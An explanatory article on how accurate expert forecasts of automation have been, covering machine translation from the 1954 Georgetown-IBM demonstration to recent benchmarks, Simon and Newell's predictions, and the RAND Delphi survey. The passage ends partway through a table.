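# How reliable expert forecasts of task automation have been

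## What counts as a correct automation forecast

An automation forecast is a claim about whether, or by what year, a machine will do work that people do. Computer scientists, engineers, economists and company executives have made such claims since the 1950s. They have predicted dates for machine translation, household robots, factories without workers, driverless cars and computers that read medical scans. Many of those dates have passed, so it is now possible to check how reliable the experts have been.

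Experts have been better at predicting which tasks would be automated than when. Machines now translate documents and drive taxis, as predicted, but widespread use has tended to arrive later than forecast, sometimes by decades. Forecasters also often expected whole occupations to disappear, but machines took over only some of the work. Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress at times. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts had expected, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

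Whether an automation forecast was correct depends on how it is scored. The same forecast can be right by one reasonable standard and decades off by another, and few forecasters said which standard they meant.

### Tasks and occupations

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Translating a letter and folding a shirt are both tasks. An occupation is a kind of job made up of many tasks. A translator, for example, also finds clients, asks the author about an ambiguous clause and takes responsibility for the translation.

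Machines often take over tasks but rarely whole occupations. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, examined what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared for reasons other than automation. Boarding-house keepers lost their customers, and telegraph operators lost their jobs because newer technology replaced the telegraph, not because machines took over their work. Bessen attributed the disappearance of only one occupation, elevator operator, largely to automation. There was a great deal of automation over those sixty years, but almost all of it was partial.

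### Five stages

Several separate events lie between a machine working once and a worker losing a job, and they can be far apart in time. In an invented example, an engineer forecasts in 1985 that machines will pick strawberries by 2000, and the table shows what happened next. The last column gives the timing error, which is the year an event happened minus the forecast year of 2000. A positive number means the forecast was too early.

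| Stage | Meaning | Invented history | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A machine does the task under chosen conditions | 1999: a laboratory arm picks ripe berries from one well-lit row | −1 |
| Technical feasibility | A machine could do the task to the stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it | 2012: a machine matches human pickers in an ordinary field, at ten times the cost | +12 |
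| Commercial service | Customers can buy the automated task in some places or conditions | 2016: growers in two counties can hire a picking machine | +16 |
| Widespread use | Machines do a large share of all instances of the task | Not by 2026 | at least +26 |
| Employment effect | The number or pay of people who did the task for a living changes | Not by 2026 | at least +26 |

The engineer and a grower who still pays human pickers can agree on every fact in the table and still judge the forecast differently. The engineer can point to the laboratory arm and say the forecast was a year too cautious, while the grower can say it is already off by 25 years.

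Real gaps between feasibility and adoption can be as wide. Elevator operation is Bessen's single case of a lost occupation. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, which cites the broadcaster NPR, the automated elevator dates from 1900, and Americans took about five more decades to grow comfortable with it. Cost can also keep a feasible task from being automated. Autor's example is Nissan, which had the same technology available in Japan and India but used robots extensively in its Japanese plants and sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level.

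The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a set of dated forecasts on the first day of 2018 and has scored them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) separates the speed of new research ideas from the speeds of hype, large-scale deployment and economic change, and thinks many people go wrong by assuming these are all the same. Whether one of Brooks's own forecasts was correct also depends on the standard used. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, by Brooks's own account, looked and felt like one. Brooks nevertheless withholds full credit because remote staff help the cars out of situations they cannot handle. If the standard is only what a passenger can buy, the service arrived eight years earlier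 than forecast (an error of −8 years), but if the cars must operate without human help, the forecast still stands.

In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when milestones would be "feasible" for AI. Low adoption doesn't show that such a forecast was wrong. Confirming a forecast about jobs, however, takes more than a working prototype. Exposure scores rank occupations by how much a technology could do or help with their tasks, but they give no dates to check. In a review of prediction methods, the research group Epoch AI found that only expert surveys give explicit years.

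### Errors of scope

A scope error is a mistake about how much of a task, an occupation or a labour market machines will take over. A forecast can contain one even when its timing is right. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict the year software starts posting entries in company ledgers but wrongly expect bookkeepers to lose their jobs as a result.

Weaving is the classic case. Bessen reports that during the 19th century machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Cloth became cheaper and people bought much more of it. If each yard needs a fiftieth of the former labour and weavers work the same hours, output has to grow fifty-fold to keep employment level, and it grew by more than that. Someone who correctly predicted the power loom and concluded that weaving jobs would disappear would have been wrong about the occupation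 despite being right about the task.

Complete automation of an occupation eliminates all its jobs, however much demand grows. Partial automation can also eliminate jobs, either because a lower price does little to raise demand or because the work moves to another occupation. In the 1980s, desktop publishing software let graphic designers compose their own pages instead of sending drawings to typesetters. Typesetting jobs fell and design jobs rose. Forecasting employment therefore requires predicting how customers and related occupations will respond, which cannot be inferred from the technology alone.

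### Forecasts that have not come true yet

If an expert predicted an event for 2000 and it has not happened by 2026, the forecast is at least 26 years early. Such a forecast is unresolved, and analysts may be tempted to leave it out of an average because its final error is unknown.

Leaving out events that have not yet happened makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. Suppose ten forecasts all gave the year 2000. Six of the events have happened, with errors of 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10 years, and four have not. The average error for the six is 4 years. Including the other four, which are already 26 years late, raises the average to at least 12.8 years. The median is more reliable because it doesn't depend on when those four events happen. Their errors will be larger than the other six, so the median for all ten is already fixed at 8 years, midway between the fifth and sixth values,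 compared with 3.5 years for the six alone.

Forecasts whose dates have not yet arrived cause the opposite distortion. If experts forecast a set of events for 2040, the only ones with a known timing error in 2026 are those that happened early. Averaging only those errors would make the experts look far too pessimistic. The remedy is to include every forecast in the count and report how many remain open. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (2023) did this in an analysis of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. It reported that 69 of 111 questions about AI had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 and that its accuracy figures covered those 69.

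Some forecasts are worded too vaguely to be judged right or wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It doesn't specify how many services count as "many", or whether a chess program counts as "high-IQ". Muehlhauser looked for large collections of old long-range forecasts that would support a firm judgement on accuracy but found none, partly because the forecasts were vague and the forecasters had rarely said how confident they were.

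### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters who do state their confidence can receive a Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as much, if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can guarantee a score of 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

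Beating 0.25 is therefore easy, especially when the events are rare. Suppose machines master 10 of 100 tasks by the deadline. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, the share of events of a given kind that happen, knows that machines master about one in ten such tasks and gives every task 10%. This forecaster scores 0.81 on each of the ten successes and 0.01 on each of the ninety failures, for an average of 0.09. An expert who scores 0.12 on the same list does much better than 0.25 but worse than the forecaster who used only the base rate. If the base rate is *b*, giving every event the probability *b* yields an average score of *b*(1 − *b*).

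Comparing a forecaster's score with the score from always guessing the base rate changes how one reads a published result. Levermore (2023) gave the median forecasts of AI researchers in a 2016 survey a Brier score of 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout. But on a list where three in ten milestones came true, a forecaster who gave each of them a 30% chance would also have scored 0.21. A scorer who takes the base rate from the finished list is using hindsight, so a rate from earlier, similar forecasts would be fairer, where one exists.

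The median forecast date is the year by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening. For a panel, it is the date with half the members' forecasts before it and half after. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that a forecaster with 50% confidence is about as likely to be too early as too late. A single event that happens after its median date is therefore no evidence of a bad forecaster, though a long run of them from the same forecaster is.

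### Who counts as an expert

The forecasts come from researchers who study a technology, engineers who build it, economists who study its effect on work, and executives with a product to sell. An engineer may have a sound idea of what a robot arm will do in five years but not of what growers will pay for it, while the reverse may be true of an economist. Executives know their own plans, but an early date can help them attract investors and customers. Grouping all of these people as "experts" hides the differences between them, and it can make researchers seem less reliable because of forecasts that executives made to sell a product.

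Even among researchers, the forecast date depends on who is asked. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the full range of human abilities, gave median dates for human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts, which collects AI forecasts, suspects that optimists are more likely to enter the field, but concedes that the AGI researchers might instead know something the others do not.

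There is reason to doubt that expertise helps much in forecasting distant dates. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, 62 of them from experts. Similar shares of experts (21 of 62) and non-experts (13 of 33) put it between 16 and 25 years away. This does not prove the experts wrong, since two groups can give similar answers for different reasons. But it fits psychologists' finding that expert judgement is good where problems repeat and feedback comes quickly. A researcher who forecasts twenty years ahead learns from the result perhaps once in a career. Armstrong and Sotala's forecasts also concern a machine that nobody had built or knew how to build, which is harder to forecast than the automation of a single well-defined task such as reading an X-ray.

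### Which forecasts people remember

The forecasts that people still quote are a poor sample of those that experts made. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient forecasts, while writers who think it hopeless list a few badly wrong ones. For automation, the wrong forecasts are more likely to be repeated, because a confident mistake about robots makes a better story than a correct forecast that little would happen.

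Retelling can also exaggerate the failures. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the sources and found that Minsky had denied saying it. Fewer people repeat the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 forecast that people and computers might need to think in partnership for 10 years or 500.

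Selection bias affects which forecasts are published, before it affects which ones people remember. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are published more often, including that they are more surprising and that readers worry more about a danger ten years away than one a century away. Sceptics' forecasts can also be missing from the data entirely. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, one database of AI forecasts included Kurzweil's prediction that it would but omitted Kapor's that it would not.

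This affects surveys less, because respondents agree to take part before they see most of the questions and do not need a striking opinion to be asked. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the median predicted date for human-level AI was earlier in public statements, by less than a decade. That difference is a rough estimate for one very broad forecast, but it is small compared with the errors of several decades in some automation forecasts.

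## Machine translation, from the 1954 forecasts to today

Translation was one of the first tasks for which experts forecast a date of automation. The best-known forecasts followed a demonstration in New York on 7 January 1954, when a computer turned more than sixty Russian sentences into good English. The people who built the system expected machines to translate technical writing within about five years. Google estimated that machines were doing most of the world's translation by 2012, but they did not match qualified translators across many languages until the 2020s.

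### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Linguists at Georgetown University, led by Léon Dostert, prepared the demonstration with IBM. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how the program worked. It had six rules and a vocabulary of only 250 items, some of them word stems and endings. Each Russian item came with one or two English equivalents and three codes. The first code determined which rule the computer applied, and the result usually depended on the codes of a neighbouring item.

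To produce the phrase "magnitude of angle", the computer had to choose between two meanings of the Russian stem *ugl-*, "coal" and "angle". The stem's code made it check the ending that followed. The ending *-a* carried the code 222, which selected the second meaning, "angle". The rule for the ending then put "of" before the noun. Another rule reversed neighbouring words, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general".

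Dostert's team also chose the sentences. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns: gasoline is obtained out of crude oil, copper is obtained out of ore, starch is produced out of potatoes. About twenty covered other subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", and reporters preferred to quote those.

The English was fluent because the team had avoided nearly everything difficult. The team used no questions, negatives or sentences with more than one clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The dictionary stored phrases such as "is determined" whole, so the program needed no grammar of verbs. Hutchins concludes that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but that the team had tailored the other dictionary entries to the demonstration. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers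 studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

### The forecasts of 1954

In IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954), Dostert said that computer translation of important kinds of text in several languages might well be "an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three years", which meant by 1957 to 1959. He cautioned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out.

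Newspapers reported bolder forecasts. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a purpose-built translating machine within three to five years. The Georgetown linguists believed they could finish their part of the system in the same time. Ubell (1954), in *It's all done by machine*, reported that the scientists hoped such machines would be "freely translating all languages" within a few years.

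Ubell also reported Dostert's estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with about 17 times as many rules, and the demonstration did not test whether the method could scale with so few added rules. Dostert had a reason to sound confident, because Hutchins thinks one of his main aims was to attract research money, which he did.

### Bar-Hillel's argument that it could not be done

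The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. Eight years later he had become its leading critic. He argued in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". His standard for high quality was the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes.

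He set out his reasons in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). It uses a four-sentence story in which a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen." Assume that "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or a playpen. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Anyone who knows English well sees at once that this pen is a playpen.
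2. Grammar and the surrounding words do not settle the matter for a machine, even if it can process the whole paragraph, because both meanings fit.
3. The reader settles it by knowing the usual sizes of things. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
4. A machine would therefore need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, which Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts because they infer them when needed. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had seriously proposed a way for machines to make such inferences as people do.
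5. Sentences like this may be rare, but they do occur, so a service that promises human quality needs a human editor.

Later systems disproved the premise that machines could not have general knowledge. Language models learn the usual sizes of boxes and pens from their training text, so nobody has to write the encyclopedia entry by entry. Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the right meaning of a word takes knowledge of the world. He also identified learning as part of the solution, since he did not believe that machines unable to learn would ever translate consistently well. But he warned researchers against overestimating word statistics, and the systems that eventually succeeded learned from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of text.

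His conclusion about editors has a separate weakness. He defined high quality by comparing averages, but he argued from individual failures. A machine that occasionally mistook a playpen for a writing pen could still meet his definition if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere than a human translator.

Bar-Hillel's warning about effort has held up better. He warned that a program might cut the possible English versions of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, and that researchers would then think most of the work was done. He expected resolving the remaining ambiguities to take many times the effort already spent. In a later article, Bar-Hillel (1962) still maintained that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific text.

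### What ALPAC measured

By the mid-1960s, US agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies on whether to continue. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), brought together measurements of quality, cost and demand.

The quality figures came from a test in which people read the same Russian documents in different English translations. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After an editor corrected the output, comprehension was still 13% lower in physics and 23% lower in the earth sciences. Samples from four systems help explain why. For example, one system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally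 "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets".

Machine translation did not save much money either. The US Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation with human editing, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. A government translation service charged only $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its translations better. There was also no shortage of translators, since the service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

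ALPAC concluded that nobody had yet achieved unedited machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It supported further research on language and computers for its scientific value, but not in the hope of better practical translation soon. A year later, Nelson (1967) found only a few US institutions with machine translation projects.

The committee also printed the 1954 sentences beside output from the 1960s and remarked that the earlier ones were more readable. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid, because Dostert's team had built its system around a small set of chosen sentences. The objection is fair, but the committee's findings on comprehension and cost do not depend on the comparison.

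### From rules to language models

Rule-based translation survived the loss of funding, and companies such as Systran sold it to governments and businesses in the 1970s. Around 1990, researchers at IBM demonstrated a statistical method. Their program estimated the most probable translation from a large collection of human translations, without using a hand-written grammar. Google launched a free statistical service in 2006. Six years later, the company estimated that the service translated as much text in a day as all the world's professional translators did in a year.

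In 2014 researchers showed that neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers as they learn from examples, could translate whole sentences. Google began moving its translation service to them in 2016. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text of all kinds, could translate passably by 2020, and the public could use them to translate through ChatGPT from late 2022.

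The table gives the approximate year each method reached each stage. It uses Bar-Hillel's standard for technical feasibility, which is unedited output as good as an average qualified translator's.

| Method | Demonstration | Technical feasibility | Commercial service | Widespread use | Employment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1954 | Not reached | 1970s | Not reached | None visible |
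| Statistics | About 1990 | Not reached | By 2006 | By 2012 | None visible in job totals |
| Neural networks | 2014 | Disputed | 2016 | From 2016 | Possible after 2019 |
| Language models | 2020 | By 2025, for many language pairs | 2022 | No reliable count | Possible after 2022 |

The disputed entry refers to a 2018 claim by Microsoft researchers that their system had matched people at translating Chinese news into English. Other researchers found that evaluators still preferred the human translations when they read whole documents instead of single sentences.

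Machine translation became widely used before it matched human quality because most users of free services would never have paid a translator. They wanted the gist of a web page or a message, so a rough translation was good enough. Machines could therefore do most of the world's translation in 2012 and still take little of the paid work.

### Quality in 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a shared test of translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems on texts including news, social media posts, speech and fiction, with several categories deliberately made harder. Professional evaluators marked the errors. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so at least one machine did better in the other nine. The best system, Google's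 Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out on top in 14 pairs.

This is good evidence that machines now meet Bar-Hillel's standard of the average translator in many language pairs. However, the comparison is with translations commissioned for a test, not with the best work human translators can do.

In the 2025 test, literary texts were the easiest category and speech was the hardest, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts. The result for fiction would have surprised Bar-Hillel. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) listed imagination and creative ability among the things a translator of novels needs, and Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up all hope of a machine producing an acceptable translation of real literature. But the English fiction in the test was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had selected the news, speech and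 social media posts for difficulty, but not the literary texts, so the test provides little evidence about how well machines translate demanding novels.

Machine translation is weaker outside standard text in major languages. Kocmi and colleagues report continuing trouble with specialist terminology, non-standard writing and grammatical gender in some language pairs. According to Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues in *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), claims that machines equal people generally concern languages with plenty of training text, and even those claims compare machines with laypeople.

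Because leading systems now score close to the maximum on standard tests, Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most of those systems get wrong. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. The human translator inferred from the men's record that the nurses are men. This is the same kind of inference as the one about the box and the pen, and the errors show that systems with a great deal of general knowledge do not always apply it. The collection does not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because contributors were looking for failures.

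The methods are still changing. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write a series of candidate translations for each passage. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best. On the 2025 WMT test material, comparing candidates in pairs worked clearly better than scoring each one separately.

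### Translators' jobs and pay

At least one 1954 forecast dealt with employment. The *Christian Science Monitor*, which had covered the demonstration in Kenny's *Robot translates nimbly* (1954), said in an editorial two days later that the world would still need many linguists. Translation was then a small occupation in the United States. In 1966, ALPAC put the workforce at fewer than 5,000, including part-timers, and called the industry "economically depressed".

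The number of jobs for US interpreters and translators rose by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, while free online translation became widespread. This figure comes from a study by Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which DeepLearning.AI summarised in *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*. The 11 occupations Handel looked at, which people thought were at risk from AI, grew by an average of 13.9%.

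The trend then reversed. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that employment of interpreters and translators fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024. Their average wage rose by 14%, but US consumer prices rose by about 23%, so its buying power fell by roughly 7%. Of the 70 occupations in the study, interpreters and translators had the highest score for how much of their work an AI assistant could help with or do.

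These figures do not prove that AI caused the decline. Broady and colleagues make no such claim, and the period includes the pandemic. The occupation also combines translators with interpreters, who work with speech, often face to face in courts and hospitals, so a fall in translation work could be steeper than the combined figure suggests. The wage survey behind the figures leaves out the self-employed, and many translators are freelancers.

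Employment grew between 2008 and 2018, evidently because demand for translation rose faster than productivity, which is also why weaving jobs grew in the 19th century. In an experiment that ALPAC described, German military translators who worked with ordinary dictionaries took 66% longer on average than those who had a computer-made glossary for the text. If every translator adopted such a glossary, customers would have to order 66% more translation to keep the same number of people busy. Online trade and the need for interpreters in public services probably drove the extra demand between 2008 and 2018.

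The main change afterwards was in the quality of machine output. In an editing trial by ALPAC, correcting that output took as long as translating from scratch. When the output is nearly right, editing is faster, and some customers skip the translator. Participants in the trial also said they would edit for less per word than they charged for translating, even though the work took just as long, which was a hint that pay might fall.

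### Scoring the optimists and Bar-Hillel

The table uses 1959, the later of Dostert's two dates, to calculate his error. He did not specify a level of quality, so the error is different for each stage.

| Stage | When translation reached it | Dostert's timing error (years) | Bar-Hillel's 1960 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1954 | −5 | None |
| Technical feasibility | By 2025, for many language pairs | Up to +66 | Right about the near future, wrong about "altogether" |
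| Commercial service | 1970s | +11 to +20 | Too early: expected services with human editors within a few years |
| Widespread use | By 2012 | Up to +53 | None |
| Employment effect | Possibly after 2019 | No forecast | None |

By 1964 the Air Force was producing machine translations, but only from Russian, and people had to correct the output. On a generous reading, that makes Dostert's forecast only about five years too early. The hope of "freely translating all languages" within a few years was wrong even by that standard. Researchers came much closer once neural systems existed. Those surveyed in 2016 gave 2024 as their median date for machines to translate as well as a fluent amateur.

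Bar-Hillel gave better advice than the optimists to anyone planning in 1960, since fully automatic translation did not reach human quality for more than half a century. But he wrongly extended a sound objection to the methods of his day to all future machines. He was also too hopeful about services combining a machine with a human editor. He thought they had a serious chance of becoming commercially practical within a few years, but ALPAC found that the Air Force's version cost more than hiring contractors.

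Victor Yngve, who ran the machine translation group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoided both errors. In a statement to ALPAC, he agreed that machine translation without editing was useless at the time, but was convinced that it would one day be feasible and economical. He expected cheaper computers to make it affordable once researchers had the necessary knowledge. He said that how soon they would have it was "anybody's guess".

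## Expert panels and prominent researchers, 1957 to 1973

Researchers forecast dates for many tasks besides translation. Between 1957 and 1973, they predicted when computers would win at chess, replace office workers, do housework and drive cars. Some forecasts came from prominent researchers such as Herbert Simon. Others were medians of the dates that panels of experts gave in surveys.

Panels and individuals made similar mistakes. The RAND panel was often right to within a few years about systems that check, record or look up information, but its forecasts for housework, driving and general intelligence were decades too early. Many experts also feared that automation would soon cause mass unemployment. Simon disagreed, and his view of employment has proved much more accurate than the dates he forecast.

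### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In November 1957 Simon, an economist and AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, spoke at a banquet of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to management decisions. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell of RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and the two men expected programs that used such rules to go far beyond the well-structured problems computers had handled until then. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), they expected machines to deal with as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

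Simon and Newell also made four predictions for the next ten years. They based these on recent results and the speed of research, according to the wording reproduced in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | +30 |
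| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that people had posed; AI systems proved more important results in the 2020s | +29 at the earliest |
| A computer will write music that critics value highly | By the 1990s a program by the composer David Cope wrote pieces in the style of Bach, but critics disagreed about their merit | +23 or more |
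| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Not by 2026 | at least +59 |

Simon and Newell correctly predicted the chess victory but were wrong about how it would happen. They had extrapolated from the progress of ideas, but the victory also depended on four decades of hardware improvements. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer of the 1950s or 1960s could.

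The fourth prediction overestimated how many psychological theories would be written as computer programs. Psychologists did start to write them that way, and Simon and Newell were among the first, but most theories in psychology never took that form.

### Simon on work and wages

Simon predicted more broadly in the 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work that a person can do. Machines still could not do all human work in 2026, so the 1985 date was at least 41 years too early. Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, and did not expect employers to replace everyone.

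The reason is in Simon's 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which described the workplace of 1985. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the essay relies on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as fast as a person at adding up invoices and twice as fast at calming an angry customer. If machines are scarce, the machine should do the invoices and the person should talk to the customer, even though the machine is better at both.

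Simon thought that machines had already overtaken people as a source of power and in many simple, repetitive tasks that combine looking and handling. People kept their greatest advantage in three abilities:

- using the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver
- using the senses and hands flexibly
- using legs to take these abilities wherever they are needed, including over rough terrain.

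By this reasoning, the last jobs to be automated would be those that need all three abilities, such as repairing the plumbing in an old house. Langlois judged in 2002 that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI. The predictions still hold for hands and legs, as robots struggle in an ordinary kitchen. The prediction about general problem solving looks less secure, because language models now solve a wide range of written problems. Simon named the right human strengths but did not foresee that automation would threaten general problem solving before plumbing.

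Simon also had a theory of what automation does to wages. Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) sets it out for an economy with one product, which people can either consume or use as capital. If the product's price is 1, competition makes the cost of producing one unit equal to 1:

*w* × *a* + (1 + *r*) × *b* = 1

Here *w* is the wage, *a* is the labour needed per unit, *r* is the interest rate and *b* is the capital needed per unit. If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and *r* is 10%, the wage is (1 − 0.44) / 0.5 = 1.12. If a new machine cuts *a* to 0.4 without using more capital, producers can make a profit at the old wage. They expand and compete for workers until the wage reaches 0.56 / 0.4 = 1.40. A method that saves capital also raises wages. In this model, wages can fall only if the new methods need so much extra capital that interest rates rise sharply.

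The result depends on people being willing to supply more capital without demanding a higher return. Replying to Digitopoly's article, the economist Ben Moll said that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by dropping this assumption. The model also has only one kind of worker, so it cannot show what happens to a typist whose skill loses its value.

In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, Simon pointed out that US unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technological change. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. The number of Americans in work more than doubled over the next six decades, so Simon was right that automation would not soon make most people unemployable. He also expected average income to double from $14,000 in 1986 to $28,000 in 2006, which requires growth of 3.5% a year. If he meant constant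 dollars, he was too optimistic, since US output per person grew by about 2% a year over those two decades.

### How the RAND survey worked

RAND developed the Delphi method, which questions experts anonymously over several rounds and reports the group's answers back to them. In 1963 and 1964 the consultant Theodore Gordon and RAND's Olaf Helmer used it to forecast up to fifty years ahead. Their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 took part. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants, and the others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

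Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. For technological developments, the procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Panellists listed developments that they thought possible within fifty years.
2. Gordon and Helmer combined the lists. For each development, every panellist divided 100% of probability among several periods, one of which was "later or never". From this the organisers worked out the year by which that person gave the event a 50% chance.
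3. The organisers told the panel where most answers agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. They also reworded some questions.
4. For the remaining disagreements, panellists saw the majority view and the minority's reasons. They then gave the years by which they thought the event had a 50% and a 90% chance.

Gordon and Helmer reported the median and quartiles of the panel's answers. A quarter of the answers fall before the lower quartile and a quarter after the upper one, so the gap between the quartiles shows how much the experts disagreed.

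One automation item began as a question about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. By the third round, the organisers were asking when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. After the organisers explained that "understand" meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. The forecasts were now closer together, but the experts were also answering a narrower question.

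The repeated rounds usually brought opinions closer. Across the four panels that predicted dates for technological developments, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles typically shrank to about 63% of its original size. On the automation panel it shrank less, to 73%.

### The automation forecasts and their outcomes

The table covers the science panel's forecast for translators and 13 of the automation panel's 25 items. The 13 were chosen because their outcomes are clear enough to judge. Gordon and Helmer plotted most dates on charts and printed figures for only a few. The automation chart lists items in order of their medians, so a range in the second column means the item's median lies between those of neighbouring items. A dash means the quartiles appear only on a chart.

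| Forecast | Median date | Quartiles | Outcome | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators (science panel) | 1972 | — | Commercial service in the 1970s, widespread use by 2012 | −2 to +7 for a service, up to +40 for widespread use |
| Computers track all aircraft and predict their paths | 1974 | 1970–1977 | By 1975, for controlled flights over the mainland US | About +1 |
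| Direct links from stores to banks | 1974–1975 | — | Nebraska supermarkets had one in 1974; common by the 1990s | About 0 for a service, +15 or more for widespread use |
| Automation of office work and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1975 | — | Not by 2026 as an overall loss of jobs | At least +51 |
| Automated search for legal information | 1975–1979 | — | Lexis opened its service to lawyers in 1973 | −6 to −2 |
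| Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1975–1979 | — | About 2016, with neural networks | +37 to +41 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1975–1979 | — | Driverless lines in Morgantown, West Virginia (1975) and Lille, France (1983) | −4 to +8 |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Software sets many prices and stock orders, but people still do the planning | At least +47 |
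| Widespread robot services, including housework and refuse collection | 1988 | — | Not by 2026 | At least +38 |
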